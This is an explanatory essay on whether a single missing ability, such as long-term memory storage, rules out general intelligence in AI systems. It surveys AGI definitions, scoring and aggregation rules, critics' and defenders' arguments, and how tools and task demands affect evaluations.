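# When does a missing ability rule out general intelligence in an AI system?

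## General intelligence, uneven abilities and how they are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the range of abilities that a person has. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a person can learn chess, run a household, argue a legal point and find the way home. The AI systems of 2026 do expert work in some fields but fail at things most people find easy. Critics take some of these failures as proof that the systems are not generally intelligent, while defenders see them as the kind of gaps that every person has. The two sides disagree partly about the systems themselves, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI and how they combine uneven scores into one verdict.

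### Language models and the systems around them

Most of the systems in dispute have a large language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next word or word fragment across trillions of words of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Later training uses example conversations, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to make the model follow instructions and work through problems. After that, developers normally leave the weights alone, and ordinary use does not change them.

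While running, the model can also use its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. If a user pastes a contract into a conversation, the contract is in the context window, but the weights contain nothing from it when the conversation ends.

Most people use a model through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools such as web search, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. The model and harness together make up the system, and the same model can score differently in different harnesses. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system. They concede that it is awkward to count a system as more intelligent because it was given a tool, and compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on receiving a calculator. Other researchers test models without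 tools.

### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile lists a system's measured level on each of several abilities or tasks, usually beside the results of a human sample. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks under the same conditions to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would then record the percentage of people the system outperforms. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They also report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

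Researchers call an ability profile jagged when its high and low points differ markedly from the human pattern. They compare it with the human pattern because people aren't equally good at everything either. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people. They subtract the human average from the model's score on a task and divide the result by the human standard deviation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The spread between these figures gives the model a jaggedness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the same measures, both above average, and its index was 0.91.

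Two tasks are far too few to characterise either model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The index also measures how much a system's scores vary across tasks and ignores how high they are, so a system equally bad at everything would have a jaggedness of zero. Neither a high nor a low index can therefore settle whether a system is generally intelligent, which requires a definition of general intelligence.

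### Three definitions of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, a scheme modeled on the levels of driving automation. It rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at the 90th and a Virtuoso system at the 99th, while a Superhuman system exceeds everyone. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

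How much one weak ability lowers a system's level depends on how strictly one reads the threshold. Morris and colleagues hold that the weakest ability determines the level, so a system with brilliant mathematics and Emerging-level memory would be an Emerging system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes the scheme as one of minimum performance across tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, state the requirement as the given percentile across *most* tasks, so a system could fail at a minority of tasks and keep its level. On either reading, a deficit can lower a system by one or more levels without ruling out AGI, since Emerging is itself a level of AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the scheme recognizes only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are.

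*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built over decades by finding which test results rise and fall together in people. Each of ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI. Bodily skills do not count. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, so graders may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

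| Ability | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing items in attention | 2 | 4 |
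| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the University of California San Diego, propose a looser definition in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*. They ask for sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. According to Erika Johnson's account of the comment for the university, they do not require perfection, mastery of every task,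 a human-like architecture, or abilities beyond the human range. They also draw no sharp line. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". People can recognise clear cases without a threshold: a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Chen and colleagues conclude that current language models qualify, which many philosophers and AI researchers dispute.

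This definition allows for gaps in ability. Chen and colleagues write that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels and with different profiles, and they want the same flexibility for machines. They require a machine to have the "core cognitive abilities" at levels comparable to people's. Much then depends on which abilities count as core, and someone who includes retaining new memories can accept the definition and reach the opposite verdict. Daniel Story made a related point in the discussion under the Daily Nous report. The *Nature* comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards the human case. Story found this puzzling because the starting definition already uses humans as the standard.

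### Averages, minimums and the means between them

GPT-5's overall result depends heavily on how its ten scores are combined. They add up to 57 out of 100. Under a minimum rule, which takes the lowest score as the overall result, GPT-5 gets 0 because it scored 0 on long-term memory storage. That score also makes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, 0.

Suppose now that an engineer supplied long-term memory storage in full and left the other nine scores as they were. The sum would rise to 67. The minimum would rise to 3 out of 10, with Speed as the new weakest ability, and the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 6.1 out of 10. Had the engineer raised Speed to 10 instead, the sum would have gone up to 64 and the other two results would have stayed at zero. (Real abilities lean on each other, as Hendrycks and colleagues stress, so an actual repair would probably move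 other scores too.)

Summing the scores gives every ability equal weight. A system that completely lacks one ability loses ten points, so it can pass only if the pass mark is 90 or lower. Hendrycks and colleagues put AGI at 100. At that mark, averaging the scores and taking the minimum give the same verdict, because ten scores capped at 10 add up to 100 only if every one of them is 10. Taken literally, this makes every deficit disqualifying, even the loss of the single point for musical judgement. Many college graduates would presumably fall short too, since Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 stands for a highly proficient individual who has mastered all the tested dimensions, which is more than a degree implies.

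Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", so they advise publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage carried 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to 44% with no change in its abilities.

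Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets excellence in one ability make up for the absence of another. He scores the same profile with a whole family of means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each member of the family is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

with the geometric mean filling the place at p = 0. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. Fourati reports the results for GPT-5 in percent: 58 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0, and 0 at both −0.5 and −1. As a summary he takes the average height of the curve between −1 and 1, which is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

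The first figure is 58, while the published score is 57; the series can be reproduced if working memory is scored 5 instead of 4. The 16 at p = 0 is an artifact of the method, because a profile with a true zero has a geometric mean of zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, which gives 16 when the scores are fractions of 1. With scores out of 100, the same constant would give about 10. Below p = 0 the curve is close to zero, so nearly all of the 24 comes from the lenient half of the range.

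Fourati also simulated a successor to GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% and everything else unchanged, and found that the overall score rose substantially. On the published profile, that change raises the geometric mean from 0 to 54%. Raising storage from 30% to 100% adds only another 7 points. This kind of scoring rule is therefore much more sensitive to whether a system has any of an ability than to whether it has a little or a lot.

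Fourati's reasons for strictness come partly from psychology and partly from engineering. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on others, weak working memory can hold back reasoning, and a complex system may perform only as well as its weakest part. The correlation among people is weak support for a rule about machines, because machines can be strong in one ability and weak in another even when the two go together in people. The argument from the weakest part is better, but it applies only to tasks that use that part, which has to be checked case by case. Fourati adds that his score of 24 for GPT-5 is closer than 58 to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That closeness is weak evidence because the scores are on unrelated scales.

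Any rule that gives weight to the lowest score also depends on how finely abilities are divided. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning includes a 0 for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on guesses. Its 6 for hearing includes zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and handling separate speech sounds. When Fourati recombined the subtests using weighted geometric means, reasoning fell from 70% to 19% and hearing from 60% to almost zero. A longer list of abilities gives people more zeros too. Someone who cannot keep a beat would fail a strict minimum rule that listed rhythm separately, yet nobody would deny that this person has general intelligence. Anyone using a minimum rule must therefore first decide which abilities are essential.

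These numbers describe a model from 2025. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile is a worked example and doesn't show what the newest systems can do.

### Disqualifiers and shortfalls

A *principled disqualifier* is a deficit that justifies denying that a system is generally intelligent, whatever else the system can do. A *narrow shortfall* is a deficit that lowers a system's performance on some tasks but does not rule out general intelligence.

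The words "by itself" exclude systems that fall short only because of many weaknesses combined. "Principled" means that the justification must come from what the ability contributes to intelligence. A zero under a minimum rule cannot provide that justification, because the rule gives a zero whether a system lacks memory or a sense of rhythm.

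## The argument from a deficit to a verdict, premise by premise

A critic who treats a deficit as a disqualifier argues as follows, with X standing for the missing ability:

1. General intelligence requires X.
2. This system lacks X.
3. Therefore this system is not generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The dispute is about whether general intelligence requires X (line 1) and whether the system lacks X (line 2). To conclude that no system of this kind will ever be generally intelligent, forecasters replace line 2 with the stronger claim that such systems cannot come to have X.

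### A verdict on one system and a forecast for a kind

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. Suppose that general intelligence requires planning over long periods, and that a system released this spring cannot do it. Then that system lacks general intelligence, even if next year's version plans well. A deficit can also be permanent and irrelevant. People will never see ultraviolet light with the naked eye as bees do. Johnson, describing the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, gives the example of an octopus controlling its eight arms independently. Nobody counts the lack of either ability against human intelligence.

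Critics sometimes move from saying that a system lacks an ability to saying that it always will, without defending the step. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If that is right, he wrote, language models are not generally intelligent now and are in principle incapable of becoming so. The conclusion about the present follows if the models do lack these abilities. The conclusion about the future also requires a reason why they will always lack them, which he does not give in his comment. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gave a reason to doubt that conclusion in the case of goals. Companies want predictable products, the commenter argued, so they have a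 commercial motive not to build systems that choose their own goals.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fuller version of the forecast. It lists six problems that larger models alone will not solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. On this view, AGI is as far away as the solutions to these problems. If even one of the six is both necessary for AGI and unsolved, present systems are not AGI. The date of AGI, however, depends on whichever necessary problem takes longest to solve, so removing one from the list could bring the date forward by years. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That is hard to reconcile with the large gain in on-the-spot reasoning, including planning, that Hendrycks and colleagues recorded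 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Pothos and Widdows take the opposite view of missing abilities in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), describing chatbots' weak perceptual and social awareness as current limitations that researchers are working to overcome. But researchers may not solve a problem just because they are working on it, and a forecast of success needs as much support as a forecast of failure.

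A forecast that a kind of system will never acquire an ability also depends on how the kind is defined. A model whose weights never change cannot store anything new in its weights. This is true by definition, but a developer could build a model whose weights do change, and the forecast would not apply to it. A forecast about all neural networks would be far more interesting but also much harder to defend, since a single network that acquired the ability would refute it.

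### Would the same deficit disqualify a person?

Chen and colleagues mostly criticize the requirement. They argue that critics who demand perfection or universal mastery apply standards that individual people fail. One of their examples is hallucination, in which a model confidently asserts something false. People have false memories and cognitive biases too, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

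Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, as Johnson reports. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next of gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have passed the lower two. They see no reason to require the third of a machine, since hardly any human passes it.

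One can turn their complaint into the rule that a deficit does not by itself rule out general intelligence in a machine if a person with the same deficit would still count as generally intelligent. A single generally intelligent person without X is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires X. Blind people, for example, show that it does not require sight. On Daily Nous, David Duffy applied the same reasoning to memory, comparing language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia.

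The rule can show only that a deficit doesn't disqualify a machine. If no person has ever had the deficit, the rule leaves open whether it does. Applying the rule also requires judging that a person and a machine have the same deficit, which often depends on how finely the deficit is described. "Sometimes asserts falsehoods with confidence" fits both people and language models. But Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that the models make mistakes of a completely different type from human ones. Another commenter there added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and expected her actual errors to fall mostly in those places, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. If that difference is real, the deficit to test is the inability to tell what one doesn't know, and ordinary human error is not a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires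 that ability.

A person with one severe deficit keeps the rest of a human's abilities. A blind woman can learn the layout of a room by touch, by sound and by asking, so her case doesn't show that a system without those alternatives can do without sight. Combined deficits make the problem worse. Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing in early childhood, learned language through touch. Someone who had never had sight, hearing or touch would have no obvious way to learn a language, although each loss alone is compatible with general intelligence. Finding a human case for each of a model's weaknesses therefore doesn't show that they are harmless together, because there may never have been a person who had all of them.

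This is a real gap in the defence, but it gives the critic only limited help. A verdict based on all the model's weaknesses together no longer rests on a principled reason why any one of them rules out general intelligence. The critic would have to say how many weaknesses are too many and also count the model's strengths, some of which are above the human range.

Some deficits are so large that no human case is comparable. Language models learn from trillions of words. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens (words or word fragments) of language, and are fully general intelligences. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint about slow learning with the example of a chess master who took ten years to reach a level that someone else reached in one, and who plays just as well.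 It is unclear whether an example involving a factor of ten also applies to a factor of many thousands, because nobody knows a person who learns that slowly and becomes an expert. A commenter on Leiter Reports thought that fairness required holding the machine to a higher standard, because a human with its memory, data and energy supply would presumably do at least as well. That is a good objection to calling the machine efficient, but a weaker one to calling it general, since how much a system consumes is a separate question from how much it can do.

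Another commenter on Leiter Reports described intelligence as a cluster concept, one that applies when enough of a set of features are present, with no single feature essential. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* comment, likewise describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another. If they are right, line 1 is false for every X when read as a strict definition. Anyone who accepts the cluster view should instead read it as a practical claim about how much depends on X. That claim can still be true, when so many other abilities depend on X that a system without it has too little of the cluster left.

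### Competence in unfamiliar situations

The fullest reply to the *Nature* comment makes this kind of practical claim. In February 2026 the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the term AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say current systems fall short of that standard because of limitations that are "central rather than peripheral": the systems are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, struggle with long chains of reasoning, have no lasting goals and need people to set and check their work.

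Their main historical witness is a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much. An agent that does well in many environments gets a high score, and the simpler ones weigh most.

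The formula partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument. Nearly every environment in the sum is new to the agent, so an agent that copes only with familiar situations scores low. But the definition sets no minimum score for intelligence and requires no particular ability. An agent that fails completely in one class of environments loses only that class's weight in the sum. Poor handling of novelty therefore lowers an agent's score a lot, and the poorer the handling, the greater the loss.

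The choice of weights is also open to dispute. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, noted that Legg and Hutter's ideal agent does best on average only under one probability distribution over problems. Without an objectively correct distribution, he doubts that anything could be a universal intelligence in their sense. He prefers to say that people, some animals and some artificial systems have different ranges of generality, with no single ranking from less to more general. The reply also cites Hendrycks and colleagues in support, but their definition grades a system on a fixed list of abilities, which is close to the practice the reply criticises.

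Still, the requirement is persuasive. A system that could deal only with situations like those in its training would be a very large collection of narrow skills, and Chen and colleagues themselves want flexible competence. The two sides disagree much more about whether models lack this competence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, can be gamed and that models often train on similar questions. They cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that medical models kept answering correctly when key inputs were missing and became unstable after slight changes to the questions. They also discount models' solutions to open mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, arguing that these mostly recombine known techniques.

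The 2025 medical result is good evidence about the models Gu and colleagues tested, but a claim about what systems lack has to be shown again for each generation. The point about recombination proves less, because much human mathematics also consists of applying known techniques to new problems. The reply also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Productivity depends on costs, regulation and how firms organise work, so small gains would be compatible with almost any view of the systems' intelligence. Reliability comes in degrees, and people's answers also change with the wording of a question. The critic therefore has to say how much instability is too much, and the reply gives no figure.

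### Like outputs from unlike processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In a 1964 experiment, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes that pigeons understand what a person is in the way humans do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models can likewise match people while working quite differently. Loru and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway.

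This finding is useful, but it doesn't support the conclusion that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into the underlying process. Loru and colleagues found the difference by also looking at how the models behaved when the evidence was poor. Their experiment is a reason to test systems in a wider range of conditions. It also identifies a candidate for X, the adjustment of confidence to evidence, which researchers can measure and developers can try to improve.

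Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, gave an extreme version of the objection on Daily Nous, using the old example of a look-up table that pairs every possible typed message with a sensible answer. A machine that only looked up the answers would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces this argument to the philosopher Ned Block and adds that a system can resemble people in the problems it solves without resembling them in its internal representations or physical make-up.

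The table does show that good answers are not intelligence by definition, but it is less helpful as a guide to actual machines. Even if messages had only a hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand, the table would need 10^400 entries, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A model with trillions of weights cannot hold such a list, so it has to work out most of its answers by a much more compact procedure. Its success over a vast range of inputs is evidence that this procedure captures something general. Maudlin considers the size of the table irrelevant, and says language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs need not be so enormous. But his argument assumes that language models are unintelligent.

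The remaining disagreement is about functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and how its states interact, whatever it is made of. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism. Someone who rejects functionalism can replace X with "the right kind of inner process". The argument is still valid, but X is no longer an ability, so no test of abilities will show directly whether a system has it.

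### Feser on mimicry and essence

The philosopher Edward Feser makes this kind of argument in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He finds three faults in the definition of intelligence that Chen and colleagues use. First, it may be circular, because "cognitive tasks" may just mean tasks that need intelligence. Second, it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as "yellowish metal" is too broad to distinguish gold from pyrite. Third, it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and language, instead of stating its essence, which Feser takes to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He also argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. On his view, improving a program therefore only makes it a better imitation of intelligence,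 just as learning better tricks brings a stage magician no closer to real magic.

The charge of circularity has some force, although Chen and colleagues rely more on clear examples than on the definition. Feser's point about essence is a stronger objection to the same-deficit rule. Feser says brain damage can block a person's capacity for mathematics or language while leaving intact the intelligence that it comes from. If he is right, we still call an injured person intelligent because of what that person is, and we can't infer anything from the case about a machine with the same test results.

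A commenter under Feser's post objected that injury can also block abstract thought and logical reasoning, the capacities Feser counts as the essence. Feser can then count the injured man as intelligent only by appealing to the man's human nature, not to any ability he can exercise. A reader who doesn't share that metaphysics can explain the case more simply by the abilities the man still has, and the rule then still holds within the limits already described.

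The charge of mimicry should nevertheless make people more careful with behavioural evidence. Closer To Truth's *AI Mimics and AI Children*, which is about consciousness, raises the idea that sophisticated behaviour in an alien species would be good evidence of a mind unless there were some special reason to think otherwise. Training on human writing is such a reason when the evidence is fluent, human-sounding talk, because a mimic would talk that way too. It is a much weaker reason to discount a correct solution to a problem whose answer appears nowhere in the training text. Feser's claim that machines never grasp meaning doesn't rest on any deficit. He would make it even about a system that equalled people at everything, so neither a new failure nor the repair of an old one could change his verdict.

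### Vannacci on the two black boxes

Alfredo Vannacci raised a related objection in an April 2026 letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind: only one is a black box*. He wrote that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes that we judge by their outputs. He argues that people are natural beings, from whom we got the concept of intelligence, and that science does not yet fully understand how their minds work. Engineers, however, built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimization of token prediction. He thinks this principle already explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, he adds that a system can be very complex without being mysterious.

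Vannacci is right that we know things about language models that we don't know about brains, and that this knowledge should affect how we interpret the models' behaviour. But the principle he names mainly describes how developers shape a model, and it doesn't explain much about what the resulting weights do when the model solves an equation. Similarly, knowing that natural selection produced the human brain doesn't explain how anyone does long division. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building capable systems. Text prediction is also only the first stage of training.

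Vannacci's standard of proof is a bigger problem. He grants that AGI is possible in principle, but asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. No machine could meet this standard once its mechanism was fully known, because that mechanism would account for its behaviour. People would fail it too once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. A complete explanation of how a system reasons is compatible with its reasoning, and may even be the best evidence that it does. Like Feser's objection, Vannacci's does not depend on any particular missing ability.

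### Which test bears on which claim

When a dispute is about a particular missing ability, researchers can investigate the deficit in several ways, each of which bears on a different part of the argument. Giving the system a tool, a notebook or a different answer format can help test whether it lacks the ability. If the failure disappears, the system may have had the ability all along, or the aid may be substituting for it.

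The number of tasks that depend on an ability is evidence about whether general intelligence requires it. If hardly any other task depends on the ability, general intelligence probably doesn't require it, however badly the system performs. The number doesn't show how long the deficit will last.

Researchers can get further evidence about the forecast by checking whether a deficit shrinks in successively larger models, and whether it comes from the network's design (its architecture) or from its training. A deficit that better training data would remove is a weak basis for claiming that such systems will never have the ability. But if general intelligence requires that ability, today's system does not qualify, whatever the cause of the deficit and even if a fix is a few months away.

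## Tools, memory and other aids: do they reveal an ability or replace it?

Some deficits disappear when an AI system gets an aid, such as a calculator, a store of notes, more time to compute or a clearer question. These deficits are weaker grounds for ruling out general intelligence than those that remain with every aid researchers try.

How an aid weakens the critic's case depends on whether it removes an obstacle or does the task itself. If a short-sighted student fails a test because she can't read the blackboard, then passes it with glasses, anyone who said she didn't know the material was wrong. A student who never learned long division can pass an arithmetic test with a calculator, but he still can't divide. A critic who holds this against him must then explain why he should have to manage without a calculator, which most adults carry in their pockets.

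With AI systems it is often hard to tell whether an aid worked like the glasses or like the calculator.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish what someone can do (competence) from what they do on a given occasion (performance). In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt this distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf criticise language model researchers for looking more readily for the equivalent of cheating than for the equivalent of panic.

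An auxiliary factor is anything other than the ability under test that causes a failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe three that affect language models. One is a task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding an oddly worded instruction.

Another is a limit on computation. A language model that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of calculation first. It can do far more if it may write out intermediate steps, and developers now train models to work this way. Millière and Rathkopf also cite an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) that repeats its internal calculations a variable number of times without writing anything. In one test sentence, someone made small lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few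 repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The weights and the question stayed the same, so the extra computation can't have supplied knowledge that the model lacked.

The third factor is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had formed a general procedure for adding, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with its results until further training removed them. A notebook or a clearer question would not have revealed the procedure. So even when a deficit persists with every aid, the ability may still be present.

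If a system only has to succeed "under ideal conditions", a defender can blame any failure on some auxiliary factor. With enough help, the system will also succeed at every task, in the extreme case because the help includes the answer. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf count something as a task demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. They also want the cause of the failure to lie outside the parts of the system that normally produce its successes.

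That rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what each part of the system does. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that such evidence is scarce. Researchers need access to a model's weights to collect it, which confines most of the work to small models and narrow tasks. For the largest systems, they usually have to infer the cause of a failure from behaviour alone.

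### Grammar, nested sentences and letter strings

Some of the clearest examples come from tests of language models built before 2025. These results are out of date as evidence of what AI systems can do, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the way researchers ask the question.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 openly available models with one billion to 70 billion weights. To test the models' knowledge of English grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked each model which sentence was more correct, 1 or 2, and separately measured, without asking, which sentence the model treated as more probable. The models generally did better on the probability measure. Models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored hardly better than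 chance when asked, so a researcher who only asked could have concluded that they knew no grammar.

To answer the question, a model has to understand the instruction and match a number to a sentence, and neither of these skills is knowledge of grammar. Similarly, children can recognise a well-formed sentence before they can explain what makes it one.

Hu and Frank also compared easier and harder ways of testing word prediction, analogies and trick questions. The gap between the two methods shrank as models grew, significantly so for every kind of task except the trick questions. If larger models do better on awkward questions, defenders have less reason to blame the wording when one of today's strongest models fails a plainly worded question. A competence that appears only in the model's probabilities refutes the claim that the model knows no grammar, but someone who asks it for help with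 a sentence still gets the wrong answer.

Millière and Rathkopf report another case, in which people and models took the same test under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the human participants had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen the test sentences with no preparation. When he put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something beyond what the task was, but so may the practice that the people had.

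The dispute over letter strings is harder to settle. In a typical problem, ABC changes to ABE, and the task is to change MNO in the same way, which gives MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then gave models an alphabet in shuffled order. Performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) answered that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did poorly without a tool for running Python code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people must also track positions, but can glance back at the alphabet while they work.

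Counting was either an obstacle here or part of the ability, depending on how one defines the ability. If reasoning by analogy means seeing that a relation in one string also fits another, then counting is a separate skill. If it also means applying the relation to unfamiliar material, then keeping one's place in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of it. Researchers could narrow the question by letting the model call a program that only reports a letter's position. If the model then succeeded, it must have worked out the relation itself. Success with a program that searched for the relation would not show this, because the program would have done the reasoning being tested.

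An aid can also show where a deficit lies without fixing it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", found by Berglund and colleagues (2024). Models that had learned in training who a celebrity's parent was often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. When the facts were in the context window, the models reversed them easily. So they had the ability to reverse the relation, and the fault lay in how training had stored the facts. But the models would still often fail a user who didn't already have the facts to paste in.

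### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues are much more suspicious of aids. They use the term *capability contortion* for using a system's strengths to make up for a severe weakness. They think these workarounds hide the weakness and create "a brittle illusion of general capability".

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is memory. A model that stores nothing new in its weights can still work on a large program if someone loads all the code into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using working memory in place of long-term memory. They say it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that accumulate days or weeks of material.

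Their other example is web search, which developers add partly to make up for models' unreliable recall of facts learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search also draws attention away from a more serious gap, the lack of a memory that grows with the system's own experience. A search engine can find the date of a treaty, but not what a colleague said about the draft last Tuesday. Developers can also let a system search private documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider database lookup a poor substitute for learning from events.

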